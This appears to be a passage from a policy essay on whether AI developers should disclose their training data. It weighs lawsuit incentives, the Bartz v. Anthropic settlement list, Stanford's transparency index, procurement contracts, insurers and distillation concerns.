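The British government has neither promised nor ruled out a legal duty to disclose training data. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The government answered in August 2026 that it was reviewing best practice on "input transparency", including what creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

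The case for a list is that an author can't negotiate a fee, enforce a refusal or correct an error if she doesn't know that a developer has her work. The usual reply is that the developer doesn't know whether it has her work either. Goodwin (2025) warned that some of the data in generative models lacks clear information about its origin or licence, which makes detailed disclosure difficult.

That reply is right about owners but much weaker about sources. A developer may have no idea who holds the rights to a page about high blood pressure in pregnancy. But its crawler needed the page's address to fetch it, and the developer could let people search those addresses without working out who owns each page. The physician would find her publisher's page, and the publisher could then prove its rights.

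A search service would also answer part of xAI's objection. If only the verified owner of a website could ask about that site, a rival couldn't use the service to copy the whole list of sources. Pirated copies on other people's sites would be harder to find, and the developer would have to search for the text rather than the website.

### Why lawsuits reward silence and break it

Shen and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could make it rational to ignore a disclosure law. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer copied 500,000 books without permission and would have to pay $3,000 per book if the owners proved it. The chance that they prove it is 20% if the developer says nothing and 80% if it publishes a list.

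- Silence: 0.2 × 500,000 × $3,000 = $300 million
- A list: 0.8 × 500,000 × $3,000 = $1.2 billion

Honest disclosure would cost this developer an extra $900 million. If its worldwide turnover is $20 billion, the largest possible European fine for a bad summary is $600 million, so silence would be cheaper even if the fine were certain. The law could change this incentive by presuming that a developer used a work unless its records show otherwise, which would make it harder for a developer without records to defend itself. French senators proposed a rule along these lines in December 2025.

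The $3,000 comes from a real case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the company for copying their books. Once a lawsuit gets far enough, American courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents, and the documents in this case showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

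To divide the money, the parties had to draw up a list of eligible books, which authors could search by name or title. The list had about 482,000 works, so the money came to roughly $3,100 per work before legal costs. The list is far more useful to an author than any summary under AB 2013, because the physician could use it to find out in a minute whether her textbook was included.

The information evidently existed, because pirate libraries catalogue their books by title, author and ISBN. The provenance of these files was in some ways better documented than that of an ordinary web page. Yet Johnston found no mention of the pirated collections in Anthropic's California summary, and no clear mention of the print books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

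A court case is still a poor substitute for routine records. The list left out most of the seven million copies, because many were duplicates or their owners hadn't registered the copyright in time. A book's presence on the list shows that Anthropic downloaded it but doesn't prove that any particular model learned from it. The case took years of legal work and ended in a settlement that applies only to one company's past conduct.

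Even a court order doesn't guarantee a complete answer. In a case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that at a hearing in September 2026 the judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea of only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". But the plaintiffs could challenge the figure before a judge who could order a better search, while a reader who doubts OpenAI's summary can only write to a regulator.

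The law is still unsettled, and a company that thinks it may win in two years has good reason not to publish a list of its training data today. Another judge held that Meta's training on books by 13 authors was fair use, and in June the authors asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. An appeal court has ruled against a defunct legal research company that used material from Westlaw. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

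### What a list leaves out

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even if the physician got her list and found the chapter on it, she wouldn't know why it was there. Developers decide which pages their crawlers visit first, which text counts as high quality and what to remove, and a list of sources shows the results of these choices but not the reasons for them. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions.

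For example, a developer's filter might keep the physician's chapter and reject thousands of posts by midwives because they contain spelling mistakes and abbreviations. The chatbot's training data might then cover drugs in detail but include little about how women describe their symptoms. Someone trying to fix this would need the filter's rules, the samples staff looked at and the alternatives they rejected. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards makes a messy process look orderly, so readers can't see where people might have objected.

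Orr's criticism is right for anyone who wants to change how developers build datasets. It matters less to an author who wants a fee or wants her work removed. She needs to know that her work is in the dataset, but she can ask for either without knowing why the developer chose it. A log kept while the dataset was being built would help both groups, and it would be harder to fabricate afterwards than a summary. But it would also give plaintiffs even more material to examine, and Orr accepts that lawsuits have encouraged secrecy.

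### Scoring companies in public

Even when no law requires disclosure, campaigners can try to embarrass companies into it. The best-known attempt is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its data, and give one point for each it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

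| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The scoring seemed to work at first. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and the average company revealed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. But most companies still revealed little about the copyright status of their training data, access to it, or the work of the people who prepared it, and were more open about subjects less likely to lead to lawsuits.

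The gains didn't last, and the score fell from 58 to 40 in the 2025 edition. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* calls this a collapse and dates it to 2026, apparently because Stanford's separate yearly report on AI repeated the December figure. The score probably fell partly because the test was harder. The 2025 edition had new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Orr notes that training data was again one of the weakest subjects.

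IBM scored 95 on the index in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM sells mainly to large businesses, which may care more about disclosure than people looking for an image generator do. The index can't show whether demands from IBM's customers caused its high score, but it does show that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Low scores seem to have done xAI and Midjourney little harm, which fits what developers told Reuel and colleagues, that they disclose only what helps sales or what the law requires.

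### Public and business buyers

A large customer could require records in its contract. The European Commission has supported model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and the 2025 version for high-risk systems includes such a requirement. The clauses largely turn Article 10's duty to document training and test data into a contractual duty to the customer, so a hospital could enforce it without waiting for a regulator. However, the clauses are optional and don't cover crediting authors.

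American federal buyers have concentrated on protecting their own data. A White House memo of April 2025 told agencies to prohibit suppliers from training commercial AI on the agencies' non-public data without explicit consent. An agency can insist on this because it can refuse to sign the contract, but it does not need to ask whose data the supplier has already used.

Businesses often want protection from lawsuits rather than information about training data. In 2023 Google promised to defend customers of its generative AI services against claims about its training data and its models' output. Microsoft and OpenAI made promises about output. A customer with such an indemnity can use a model without knowing what it was trained on and leave the legal risk to the supplier. This gives the supplier more reason to know what is in its training data but no reason to disclose it. It is hard to find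 a public contract that requires a chatbot supplier to list its training sources, though most contracts with these suppliers are confidential.

Adobe is the best example of a company that sells the origin of its training data as a feature. It trained its Firefly image generator on licensed stock pictures and public-domain material, and advertised it as safe for commercial use, which some businesses evidently value. But some photographers complained that Adobe had relied on the general terms of its stock library without asking them about AI. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some with Midjourney. An outside audit could have found the AI-generated images before they were reported in the press.

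### Insurers and consumers

Insurers have more reason than most to ask questions about an AI system, since they pay when something goes wrong. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from underperforming AI. For example, if a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when the policy began and later fell to 85%, the customer could claim. To sell this policy, the insurer needs a good test at the start and another after the loss, but it doesn't need to know who wrote the training data.

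The risk of a copyright claim depends directly on where the training data came from, so an insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer with good licences. So far, insurers have mostly limited their exposure instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. No insurer seems to have made records of training data a condition of cover. That could change if insurers collected enough claims to price the risk, but for now avoiding it costs them less than investigating it.

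In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Ipsos ran for the music service Deezer, 65% said companies shouldn't be allowed to train AI on copyrighted material. Deezer had an interest in the result, and respondents could object without paying anything. A better measure would be whether consumers pay more for a product trained with permission. The non-profit Fairly Trained has certified such products since January 2024, but most of the first nine companies on its list made music tools, whose customers are often musicians themselves and may not be typical consumers.

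### Developers afraid of being copied

AI companies also worry about unlicensed training on their own models' output. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

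Vincent hopes this will make developers want records. If a hospital bought only models with a signed history, a copied model would be harder to sell, because its maker couldn't honestly account for its data. But a developer can fight distillation without revealing its own sources. It can close suspicious accounts, sue for breach of its terms or put a hidden mark in its output.

The European form could give developers a better reason to support disclosure. It includes a question about which AI models generated the synthetic training data. A company that had distilled Claude would have to name Claude, omit it and risk a fine, or answer vaguely. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if the Commission enforced that question strictly against their rivals. It would be hard for them to ask for that while giving vague answers themselves, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra does not identify the "third-party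 models" the company used.

### Whether buyers care only about results and price

The usual objection to Vincent's premise is that customers want a good answer at a low price and won't pay to know where the training data came from. This looks broadly right for individuals, and the evidence from businesses supports Vincent only slightly more. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked 600 people who buy technology for American companies why they had switched AI models. Security and safety came first, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. Businesses therefore consider more than results and price, but the origin of the training data was not among their main reasons for switching.

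The objection assumes, however, that buyers can see the results. Suppose a hospital tries two chatbots on 500 questions each, and one gets 82% right and the other 80%. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

The hospital can't tell which model is better. If the prices are also close, it might reasonably choose the developer that can show it trained on current guidelines and checked its training data for the test questions. Because the test results are uncertain, a record of the training data is useful even to a buyer with no interest in authors' rights. It is less useful when one model is clearly ahead or the hospital can afford a much larger test.

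A hospital that wants such a record may also be unable to get it from its supplier. Hospitals usually buy from a company that built a health product on someone else's model, and that company may know no more about the training data than what is in OpenAI's seven pages. One hospital has little influence over OpenAI, but a purchasing group that buys for hundreds of hospitals could require the record as a condition of sale, and its suppliers would then have to press OpenAI for it.
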